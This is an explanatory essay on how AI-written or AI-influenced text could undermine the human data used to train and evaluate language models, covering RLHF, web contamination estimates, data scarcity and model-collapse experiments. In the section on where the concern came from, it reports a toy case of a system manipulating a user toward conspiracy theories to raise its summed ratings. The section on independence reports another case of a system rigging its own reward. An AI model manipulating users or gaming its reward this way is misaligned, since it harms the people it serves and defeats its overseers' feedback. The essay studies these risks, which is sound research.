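# How AI use could erode the independent human data that AI models are trained on and judged by

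## What human data does for AI models and what makes it independent

Human data is the text, labels and judgements that people produce and that developers use to train or test AI models. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. They learn to do this from very large amounts of writing, most of it by people. People also compare a model's answers so that developers can adjust its behaviour, and write many of the questions and answer keys used to test how well it performs.

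Training and judging AI models on human data assumes that people's writing and opinions do not come from the models. That was a safe assumption before chatbots came into wide use. It is less safe now that people use models to help them write, label data and rate outputs, and researchers have begun to ask whether human data can still correct the models if it is also shaped by them.

### Three uses of human data

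During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Immediately after this stage, it does little besides continue documents. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large open model that receives the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to a governor, a senator, an internet gambling law and a remark about the Gregorian calendar, much as a web page might.

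Turning such a model into an assistant takes a different kind of data. In the classic recipe, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022, developers first train the model on example questions and answers. They then show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and use those records to train a second model, called the reward model. It gives any text a single score that estimates how much people would like it. In the last step, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

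Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course that a person can often pick the stronger of two answers without being able to produce one as good. The usual formula for turning comparisons into scores comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B has the score r_B, the probability that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. After that, the reward model scores answers in place of people, who never see most of them. Any taste that ran through the recorded choices therefore affects every score the model gives.

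Human judgement is also used to test models. Some tests are fixed sets of questions with answers that people decided in advance. In others, people compare models' answers directly, as on the public platform Arena, where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote. Because people are slow and expensive, developers leave much of the scoring to an AI judge, a model that grades outputs in a person's place. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more and one from a model costs less than a cent. But AI judges have faults, such as tending to rate their own answers above those of other models, and people still have to create the benchmarks and the correct answers used for scoring.

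One piece of writing can pass through all three uses. Suppose a student asks a writing assistant for an essay on whether cities should ban cars from their centres. The assistant offers two drafts and she clicks on the one she prefers, which produces preference data. She changes a few sentences and posts the essay on her blog, where a program that collects web pages picks it up for the next round of pretraining. A year later, a developer tests how well a new model argues by giving it the same question and asking a panel of readers to grade the result. The student is on the panel, and the drafts she has read since have partly shaped her idea of a well-argued essay. The developer records the click, the blog post and the grade as human data.

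Developers no longer rely only on human data. Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human writing as worked examples. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for a correct result or a passing test, which leaves little to human taste. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists both people and language models as sources of preference data. Academic work finds that the two perform comparably, yet the leading companies still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. This may be because, by Lambert's rule of thumb, human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while synthetic preference data is the reverse. Collecting more labels averages out noise but makes a shared bias look more certain. If annotators (the people who label data or compare outputs, usually for pay) came to share the models' biases, developers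 would be paying a dollar for much the same data they could get from a model for a cent.

### Why a reference has to stand apart

Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high. Its owner dips it in a bath, writes down the reading as the bath's temperature, and then checks the thermometer against the note. The two agree, and they would still agree if the thermometer were ten degrees off, because both have the same error.

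Scientists meet subtler versions of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses an experimenter who tests whether objects expand when they warm up by using a mercury thermometer, which itself relies on mercury expanding. The experimenter can avoid this circularity by calibrating the thermometer against an instrument that works on another principle, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer. Metrologists, who specialize in measurement, have made the general idea a rule. JCGM's entry on *metrological traceability*, in the field's international vocabulary, requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations from a result back to a reference.

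Circularity is rarely complete. Suppose a model's error is e, and a fraction c of that error has passed into the human judgement used as the reference. Comparing the model with this reference then reveals an error of (1 − c)e, which is the whole error when c = 0 and none of it when c = 1. If c = ½, a thermometer that reads four degrees too high is checked against a reference that reads two degrees too high, so it appears to be off by only two degrees. If the owner lowers its reading by two degrees and the reference doesn't change, the two will agree perfectly and the owner will stop correcting, though both still read two degrees too high.

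A human record that AI has partly shaped can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes how scientists improved the standards for temperature by repeatedly using instruments and theory to correct each other, even though they had no starting point free of assumptions. That history is encouraging for AI where there are checks other than human judgment, such as running a program or verifying a proof, which can expose errors that models and people share. But there are few ways besides asking human readers to check whether an essay on car bans is fair to both sides.

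### A definition of independence

Human data is independent if people would have written the same text, or given the same verdicts, without the influence of the models it is used to train or judge.

Text written by a person is not necessarily independent of AI, since someone can type every word of an essay and still have taken its outline from a chatbot. Judgements need extra care because preference data consists of verdicts on model outputs, so it could not exist without a model. The sensible test for a verdict is whether the judge would have made the same choice between the same two outputs without the model's earlier influence. For example, a student's choice between two drafts passes if she would have picked the same one had she never read one like it.

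The definition is also stricter than some purposes require. A newspaper column that corrects a chatbot's false claim fails the test because it would not exist without the chatbot, yet this kind of text exposes errors. The damage comes from the carried-over error, the c in the thermometer example. Data that passes the test can also be inaccurate, since annotators may favour long or flattering answers for reasons unrelated to AI.

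Research on predictions that change what they predict offers a formal version of independence. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) treats the data as dependent on the deployed model. A survey with the same title (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The map from θ to D(θ) is called ε-sensitive if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is never more than ε times the distance between θ and θ′. When ε is zero, the data stay the same whichever model is in use, as machine learning ordinarily assumes. When the data do change with the model, repeated retraining can settle at a stable point, where the model is the best available fit to the data its own deployment produces. Data collected there won't reveal a problem even if a better model exists, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to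 echo chambers.

The formula compares one deployed model with another, so it can miss an influence that all writing assistants share. If every assistant pushed writers toward the same phrases, switching between them would change little and ε would be close to zero, even though the text would differ from what people would have written without an assistant.

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has a similar concept. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process uninfluenceable if what the system learns about its goal depends only on facts about the world and never on its own actions. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. If the parents agree, the child learns their shared view from either one. But if the mother is sure to say banker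 and the father doctor, the child determines the answer by choosing whom to ask.

They also define a weaker property, unriggability, under which a system cannot shift the expected outcome, and show how little it can guarantee. A chess program is assigned white or black by a coin toss and normally earns its reward when its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the two rewards so that it earns by losing, which is much easier. The chance that a white win is rewarded is one half either way, but the swap reverses which result is rewarded in every game. Likewise, annotators' individual labels may have changed even if the average has not.

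### Scarcity, contamination and dependence

Complaints that AI is "polluting" its own training data tend to run together three claims that call for different evidence and different remedies.

Scarcity means that developers are running out of human data they have not already used. A company that trains only on books printed before 2000 will eventually use them all, even though no model wrote any of them or influenced their authors. The solution is more text, or methods that get more out of the same text.

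Contamination is the presence of synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated, in a dataset that people treat as human. It can occur even when human data is plentiful. If millions of people wrote more on the web every year without ever using a chatbot, while spam sites published AI-generated pages without saying so, a dataset collected from that web would be contaminated, although its human pages would be as independent as ever. A perfect detector (a classifier that estimates whether AI wrote a text) would solve the problem. Synthetic data that developers make on purpose and label as such is not contamination, and Lambert holds that the leading models need it.

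Human data can become dependent on AI through its influence on the people who write it. This could happen even if people wrote everything themselves, in growing quantities, and no generated text ever entered a dataset. If the writers regularly read chatbot prose, they could pick up its vocabulary and stock arguments, and come to judge a good answer by its example. There would be no shortage of human text and no generated text for a detector to find, but collecting more of the same kind of writing would not make the data more independent.

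The three problems overlap in practice. The student's blog post is contaminated because most of it is the assistant's text, and it is dependent because the draft influenced even the few sentences she changed. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. A developer who throws out every doubtful page to reduce contamination makes usable text scarcer.

### Where the concern came from

The oldest part of the argument dates from 1928, when, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the behaviour it was meant to predict and so invalidate itself. Recommendation systems are a modern example. When a platform expects a visitor to like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a later survey, describes the usual response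 as retraining on the new data and then facing the same problem again.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) applied the point to alignment, where the standard methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. In their toy example, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it converts him, and he rates later ones at +100. Over more than two rounds, a system that adds up his ratings as they arrive gets the highest total by converting him.

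Separately, and mostly since 2023, researchers have studied what happens when models train on the output of earlier models. The best-known result is model collapse, in which models lose rare content and then quality. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) observes that this work has largely taken users' preferences as given, and instead lets them drift toward what the model produces. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) had already described how models and users influence each other. It argues that developers wrongly treat preference data as a source of truth that the model has not influenced, while users take the model for an objective third party. A user whose chatbot repeats her own opinion then takes this as independent confirmation, and expresses the opinion more strongly in her next round of feedback.

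### The chain of claims

The concern consists of six claims. The first five are enough for a gradual loss of correction, but a self-reinforcing loop also requires the sixth.

1. Models still need human data that model output cannot replace. Models that improved without any new human text or judgement, and proved it on sound tests, would count against this.
2. AI plays a part in a substantial share of the text, labels and votes that people now produce. Surveys, usage records and detectors can estimate the share.
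3. AI use changes the content of that material, and changes it toward the models' own habits. Experiments can compare people who work with a model and people who work without one. Changes that scattered in all directions would add noise and little else.
4. The changed material reaches training sets and tests, because developers cannot recognise it or do not remove it. Audits of datasets and of annotators' work bear on this.
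5. Models that developers train or judge with such material keep errors that independent data would have exposed. Showing this takes a comparison in which the two kinds of data differ in little else.
6. The resulting models influence people in turn, and this effect outweighs whatever pulls the other way, such as fact-checking, abilities that models gain without human input, and reference data (data from a source the model has not influenced, mixed into each round of training). Qiu and colleagues name the first two of these forces and leave open how they interact with the loop.

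## How much new text is written by AI and how much human text remains

The second claim in the chain is that AI plays a part in a substantial share of what people now produce. This is easiest to check on the web, because anyone can download a large part of it. Common Crawl, a non-profit, archives a snapshot of the public web about once a month, and AI developers filter these snapshots for text to pretrain models on.

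### A tenth of the web, a third of recent pages

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026) examined 490,000 English-language web pages, 10,000 drawn at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2021 to July 2026. An open detector from the company Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and the study counted a score of 0.2 or more as a meaningful sign of AI authorship or editing.

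In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages reached that score. Among the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did.

Two basic checks support the 10% figure. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably human pages that it misclassified, so false alarms account for only a small part of the total. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector and got a similar overall share. The two detectors agreed on 96% of the pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because most pages are human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61.

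The 35% figure is less reliable. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, which leaves at most about 1,500 dated pages per snapshot. These pages are not a random sample. News stories and blog posts probably carry dates more often than shop pages do.

AI text is also unevenly spread. In the 2026 snapshots, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org, and around 1% on .edu and .gov. Even the .edu and .gov rate is about double what it was before ChatGPT, though it is based on only about twenty flagged pages.

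Word counts offer a rough check that needs no detector. Pew Research Center found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023, and that words common in AI text, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled in frequency. But most of the rise in these words came between the first and second halves of 2023, when the share of .com pages flagged as AI rose only from 1.6% to 2.8%. For the extra flagged pages to explain that whole rise, roughly one in twelve words on them would have to be one of these words. Something else must have raised the count, perhaps a change in which sites the crawl reached.

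### Stock and flow

The 10% describes a stock, which is everything in the snapshot, old pages included. The 35% is closer to a flow, meaning what people and companies have added lately. If 28% of a crawl is recent and 35% of the recent pages are AI text, then AI text makes up 0.28 × 0.35 = 0.098 of the crawl, or about 10%. More generally,

s = r × a

where s is the synthetic share (the fraction of a training set that comes from models), r is the fraction of pages that are recent, and a is the AI share among those. Nobody measured the 28%. It is simply the value that makes the other two numbers fit, assuming that dated pages resemble undated ones.

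The share of AI text in a web crawl can keep rising long after the share among new pages has levelled off. Suppose that new pages replace a fifth of a crawl each year, and that half of all new pages are AI text. A crawl that starts with 10% AI text reaches 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% after one year and about 24% after two, and it keeps rising towards 50%.

Developers have some control over r. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and a page it saved in 2015 remains as someone wrote it. A training set that pools many years of snapshots will therefore have a lower synthetic share than the latest snapshot alone, but it will be less informative about recent events.

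### What new sites contain

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, directly measured how much new web text is written with AI, using the Internet Archive's dated copies of web pages. They aimed for 10,000 addresses in each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025, with no more than one page per site. For each address they took the oldest copy and kept its longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. After testing four detectors, they chose version 3 of Pangram's commercial detector, which made no mistakes in their trials on texts of more than 50 words. The share of new sites that it classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from about zero before ChatGPT to roughly 35% by mid-2025. The true share may be somewhat higher, because old pages that were archived late count as new.

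Pew Research Center cites this result as broadly in line with its own 35%. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because Dolezal's team measured sites that were new in mid-2025, while Pew's figure covers all pages dated since November 2022. If the AI share of new pages had climbed steadily from zero to 35% over thirty months and then stayed there until July 2026, the average for the whole period would be about 23%. Pew's figure is higher, so either the crawl contains more pages from the later months, the AI share has kept rising, or dated pages are unusually likely to be AI text.

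Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web. For each belief, they chose a measure they could calculate for every monthly sample and checked whether it correlated with that month's share of AI text. The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no relationship.

| Belief | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
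|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are becoming less diverse | Average similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing is becoming artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Factual errors are becoming more common | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pages link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Text is longer and says less | How far a page's text compresses | −0.02 | 0.89 |
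| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The data supported only the first two beliefs. Monthly correlations are weak evidence by themselves, since anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with AI text. The direct comparison between AI pages and other pages is more persuasive. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and their average score for positive sentiment was 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. As pages like these make up a growing share of a crawl, the crawl becomes more uniform and more positive even if human writing stays the same.

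The four beliefs that failed their tests could still be true. With 33 monthly data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the tests could easily miss a moderate effect on style. The test of factual accuracy was even weaker. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out that fifty annotators checked claims from five articles each, or roughly 250 sites out of a sample meant to contain about 10,000 a month. They could catch only clearly refutable claims, so vague or uncheckable statements passed. The public is more convinced than the evidence warrants. Most of the 853 American adults the team surveyed agreed with every one of the six statements, and 83% of those asked thought individual styles were disappearing.

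Graphite, a firm that works on search rankings, reports a higher figure for the flow of new text. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts primarily AI-generated text at 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years, and says the share has stayed at about half since early 2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm sampled 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl, kept only articles and list-style pieces of at least 100 words, and ran them through three detectors. The sample therefore leaves out most other kinds of page. None of these measurements comes near the prediction in a 2022 Europol report, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

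### Why one estimate is three times another

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) estimates from 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl snapshots that 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For pages only in English, the estimate is 32.8%, more than three times what Pew Research Center reported for the month before, although both teams used the same open Pangram detector.

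Part of the gap comes from AI text that the detector misses. Visokay and colleagues object that a plain count of flagged pages inherits the detector's errors, and they correct for them. The basic version of such a correction is short. If a detector catches a fraction h of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction m of human ones, the share it flags is f = s × h + (1 − s) × m, and therefore

s = (f − m) / (h − m).

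The open Pangram model caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts in test collections outside its training data. With h = 0.725, m = 0.01 and f = 0.10, the formula gives about 13% instead of 10%.

The choice of pages to count matters more. Visokay's team excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text after removing menus and other boilerplate, which left only 58% of the pages in the archive. If the shorter pages contained no AI text, excluding them would raise the 13% to about 22%, still well short of 32.8%. The two teams probably also gave the detector different text or used different score cutoffs, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the larger study and only about 1% in the smaller one.

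The higher estimate depends on assumptions that are hard to test. The team measured how often the detector misses AI text in labelled collections, but nobody knows whether it misses the same proportion on real web pages. The team acknowledges that it can't use the web data to distinguish a change in the detector's sensitivity after 2021 from a change in the amount of AI text. The second detector did little better than chance on web pages in the fitted model, so the result depends heavily on the first. Some of the team's other choices lower the estimate, such as treating nearly every flag before 2022 as a false alarm. Between a tenth and a third of English pages in a mid-2026 crawl probably contain AI text. The share of words that models wrote is lower, because a page that a person wrote and a chatbot edited counts in full.

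The stock is also growing faster. Visokay and colleagues find that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. If the flow has levelled off everywhere, the stock should be rising a little less each year, as in the example above (8 points, then 6.4). Graphite's plateau may hold for articles while the AI share of shop pages and company sites keeps rising, or site owners may be replacing their pages faster than they used to.

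Both teams agree on where AI text is rare. Visokay's team estimates that 29.5% of .com pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages contain AI text. The team also sorted sites into groups by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least connected, which includes many sites for dog walkers, roofing contractors and pizza restaurants. The two least connected groups account for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. The amount of AI text in a developer's training data will therefore depend a good deal on which sites the developer favours.

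All these figures measure contamination and leave out dependence, so the unflagged remainder is an upper limit on the independent text in a crawl.

### When developers run out

Even a web free of AI text would hold a limited amount of writing. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a forecast from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), after adjusting for quality and repetition. It projects that if trends continue, developers will be training models on datasets as large as this entire stock between 2026 and 2032. This would happen sooner if they overtrained their models, which means training a small model on more text than is efficient for its size to get good results from a model that is cheaper to run.

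The forecast window has now begun, and the forecast predates much of the growth in AI text. If demand for text doubles every year, losing a tenth of the stock to contamination would bring the limit forward by only about eight weeks, and losing a third by about seven months. Doubling the stock of human text would delay the limit by only one year.

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the forecast, compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" that uses up a finite natural resource, Fortune (2024) reported. The comparison is only partly right, because text can be reused after a model has trained on it. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that progress could continue with synthetic data, with learning transferred from fields with plenty of data, or with methods that get more out of each document. Synthetic data makes models more reliant on other models, but getting more out of each document requires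 no new text.

The forecast also treats old and new tokens as interchangeable, which they more or less are for grammar or Roman history. Training a model to answer questions about a programming library released last spring, however, requires text written since then, which comes from the part of the web where AI text is most common. For this kind of knowledge, how much people still write in public matters more than how much older text exists.

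### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, shows how far the volume of public writing can fall. New questions dropped 99.3%, from 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month, to 1,442 in July 2026, according to counts from Stack Overflow's database reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site. The true decline is probably larger, because the database omits deleted questions and older questions have had more time to be deleted.

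AI can't fully explain the decline in questions. They fell 39%, from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT arrived, and many users had complained about hostile moderation. By 2025 the number had fallen another 92%, to about 109,000. There is no comparison group to show how the site would have fared without chatbots, but the decline became much steeper soon after a direct substitute appeared, which is strong circumstantial evidence that chatbots sped it up.

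The loss would matter less if the archive had already answered the missing questions. A study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, described by Knowledge at Wharton, suggests that this was so at first. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. Programmers seemed to be taking routine problems to the chatbot and new ones to each other. But by July 2026 the site was receiving fewer than about 1,700 questions a month in total, so questions that combined topics in new ways must have fallen too.

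The archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers remains available under licences that allow reuse. It will help least with the newest tools, for the reason given above.

### Text that exists out of reach

A programmer who stops posting on Stack Overflow may instead type the same questions, in her own words, into a chatbot, and the company that runs it may keep them in a private log. A model now writes the answers, which other programmers would once have written. So part of the decline in public posts comes from questions that only one company can now access, and part comes from answers that people no longer write.

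Crawlers also can't read text behind a login or inside an app, and website owners can tell them to stay away, including from pages that were once open. Visokay and colleagues note that these limits exclude many of the major social media platforms, and their own length requirement removes short standalone posts and reviews. Pew Research Center says that paywalled sites are probably underrepresented too. Neither team estimates how much human writing is missing.

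When a site blocks crawlers, developers lose access to its writing even though its users may be writing as much as ever. Blocking can also raise the AI share of the pages that crawlers still reach. If a crawl covers 75 human pages and 25 AI-generated ones, and sites with 25 of the human pages then block the crawler, the AI share rises from 25% to 33% even though no new text has been written. If newspapers and forums are more likely to block crawlers than sites full of generated pages are, some of the measured growth in AI text could come from blocking.

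Developers can buy access to some of the text that public crawlers can't collect. Reddit, a large discussion site, sells access to its users' posts and in June 2025 sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over alleged unauthorised use of them for training. PPC Land reports that data licensing brought Reddit 36 million dollars in one quarter, compared with 549 million from advertising. Stack Overflow has less bargaining power because its licences already allow others to reuse its archive. Developers who can pay therefore have access to more human text than a public crawl suggests, while academic researchers and small companies are limited to what is openly available.

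Licensed text can also be AI-generated. A publisher's archive from before 2022 is free of chatbot text whether or not it was ever on the open web, but a paid feed of this week's forum posts may contain a lot of it. Edited sources may also contain some. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly at small local outlets.

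## What happens when models train on the output of earlier models

Some of the AI text on the web will end up in the training data of new models, which will then produce more of it. The most feared result is model collapse, in which models lose rare content and then decline in quality. Researchers have produced model collapse in experiments many times. Whether it happens outside the laboratory depends on how much human text each new model is trained on and what developers do with their old data.

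### How rare content disappears

A dataset generated by a model can leave out rare phrases even if the model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly. Suppose a developer uses such a model to generate a dataset of the same size for training the next model. A phrase that occurred k times in the old dataset will occur k times in the new one on average, but the actual count varies, and the chance that it is zero is about e^(−k). That chance is about 1 in 22,000 for a phrase that occurred ten times and 37% for a phrase that occurred once.

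A phrase that drops out does not return, because it is not in the next model's training data. The remaining phrases can drop out in the next round in the same way. By this arithmetic, a phrase that started with a single occurrence vanishes within five rounds about 73% of the time, and within ten rounds about 84% of the time. Common phrases last longer, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the best-known paper on the subject, shows that only one item is left if the rounds continue indefinitely. The chance that a given item is the one left equals its share of the original data. Biologists call the same process genetic drift when small populations lose gene variants by chance.

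Unlike a table of counts, a language model can write sentences that were not in its training data. It may therefore recover some of what a sample missed, but it also makes mistakes that simple counting would not. Shumailov and colleagues describe two kinds. The model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to a population with two humps, which peaks in the gap between them. The training procedure may also settle on a poor fit when a better one exists. The next model, trained on this one's output, learns these mistakes and adds its own.

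The team calls the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, a model's output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

### A worked example with a bell curve

The simplest case to calculate is a model with only two numbers, the mean and variance of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Each new model's mean and variance are estimated from 100 values drawn from the previous model's curve.

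The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. A sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small, on average by a factor of (n − 1)/n for n values. The expected variance after t generations is therefore

E[v_t] = (1 − 1/n)^t × v_0.

With 100 values, each generation loses 1% of the expected variance, which is too little to notice. After 100 generations, only about 37% is left (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

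Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. Most sequences therefore lose variance, while a few with enormous variance keep the average constant. After 100 generations, the median sequence has about 36% of its original variance left with the correction and about 13% without it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance goes to zero for any sample of three or more values.

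The mean also drifts, so the typical curve ends up in the wrong place as well as too narrow. With the corrected estimate, the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point grows by 1/100 of the original variance in each generation and equals the original variance after 100 generations.

Larger samples slow all of this down. After t generations with n values each, the fraction left is roughly e^(−t/n), so with a million values it takes a million generations to fall to 37%. Pretraining datasets contain trillions of tokens, and developers release new generations of models perhaps once or twice a year, so this kind of narrowing would be far too slow to matter. But a phrase that occurs only once still has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation, however large the dataset is.

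### The experiment with Wikipedia text

To see whether real language models behave like this, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block with 64 more, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They repeated this for several generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

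The team measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 34 means the model does as badly, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. Training on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. The later generations, which trained only on generated text, predicted real Wikipedia text less well than the first but still learned part of the task. When the team kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, predictions worsened only slightly.

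The damage is easier to see in the generated text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant sentences about Revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. Across the whole dataset, later generations produced more of the sequences that the first model rated as likely, but also a growing number of strange ones that the first model would never have produced.

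Generated text often contains repeated phrases, so the team checked whether repetition alone caused the decline. When they penalised the models for repeating themselves, perplexity doubled.

The experiment is a proof of concept, and some of its conditions make collapse more likely than it would be on the web. In the main version, the training data included none of the original articles after the first generation. The team also generated text with beam search, which favors high-probability continuations and so discards unusual wordings. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors grew faster at a low temperature, which also keeps a model close to its most likely words. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from the generation method, regardless of the number of rounds.

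### Replacing old data or keeping it

Existing web data remains available when a new model comes out, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of training successive models on earlier models' output. In one, each model's output replaced the previous training set. In the other, it was added to all the earlier data, including the original set.

Researchers trained four small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, they used the latest model to generate as much text as the original collection contained, then trained a fresh model. When they replaced the earlier data with the generated text, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories. One model's eighth-round output included the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they added the generated text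 to the earlier data, the models stayed as good as the first or improved slightly.

Keeping old data also makes the training set larger, which alone could have explained the difference. To test this, the team replaced the old data each time but generated a larger synthetic dataset, to match the size of the growing collection. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories had helped in a way that more generated stories could not.

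A simple mathematical model gives the same ranking. In linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy examples, error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each model learns only from the previous model's output. If all the data are kept, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the collection after round i. Its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives each model's error as a multiple of the first model's.

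| Round | Only the latest output | A larger synthetic dataset each round | All data kept, including the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The result is reassuring about average error, but less so about rare content. When the team ran the same comparison on photographs of faces, keeping the old data preserved the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but the models stopped generating details such as glasses and accessories. Error also rose over the rounds, although far more slowly than when new data replaced the old.

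TinyStories is an odd choice for a study of human data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. The experiment shows that models can preserve the distribution they started from, but it did not test how well they preserve the variety of human writing, which has far more rare content to lose.

### Whether a small synthetic share stalls progress

Errors that stay bounded can still do harm. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that even 1% synthetic data in the training set can stop additional data from improving a model.

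They too study linear regression. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of quantities the model has to learn, σ² the noise in the examples, and s the synthetic share. The synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how wrong. When n is much larger than d, the error is approximately

error ≈ σ² × d/n + s² × c².

The first part shrinks as the dataset grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so it sets a floor that more data can't lower if the synthetic share stays the same.

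Any share above zero creates a floor, so the formula has no threshold at 1%. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the same line of work for a share as small as 0.1%. But the floor is proportional to the square of s, so at 1% it is a ten-thousandth of what it would be if all the data were synthetic. If σ² and c² are both 1, reaching an error that low with human data alone would take 10,000 examples for each quantity. Progress does stall eventually, but perhaps only once the model is good enough for most purposes.

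The same formula shows that synthetic data helps a developer who has little human data but harms one who has plenty. Suppose σ² = 1 and the synthetic data is fairly good, with c² = 0.01. A developer with 100 human examples per quantity has an error of about 0.01, and adding an equal number of synthetic examples lowers it to 0.005 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0075. A developer with 10,000 human examples per quantity starts with an error of 0.0001, and adding an equal number of synthetic examples raises it to about 0.0026, roughly 25 times as large.

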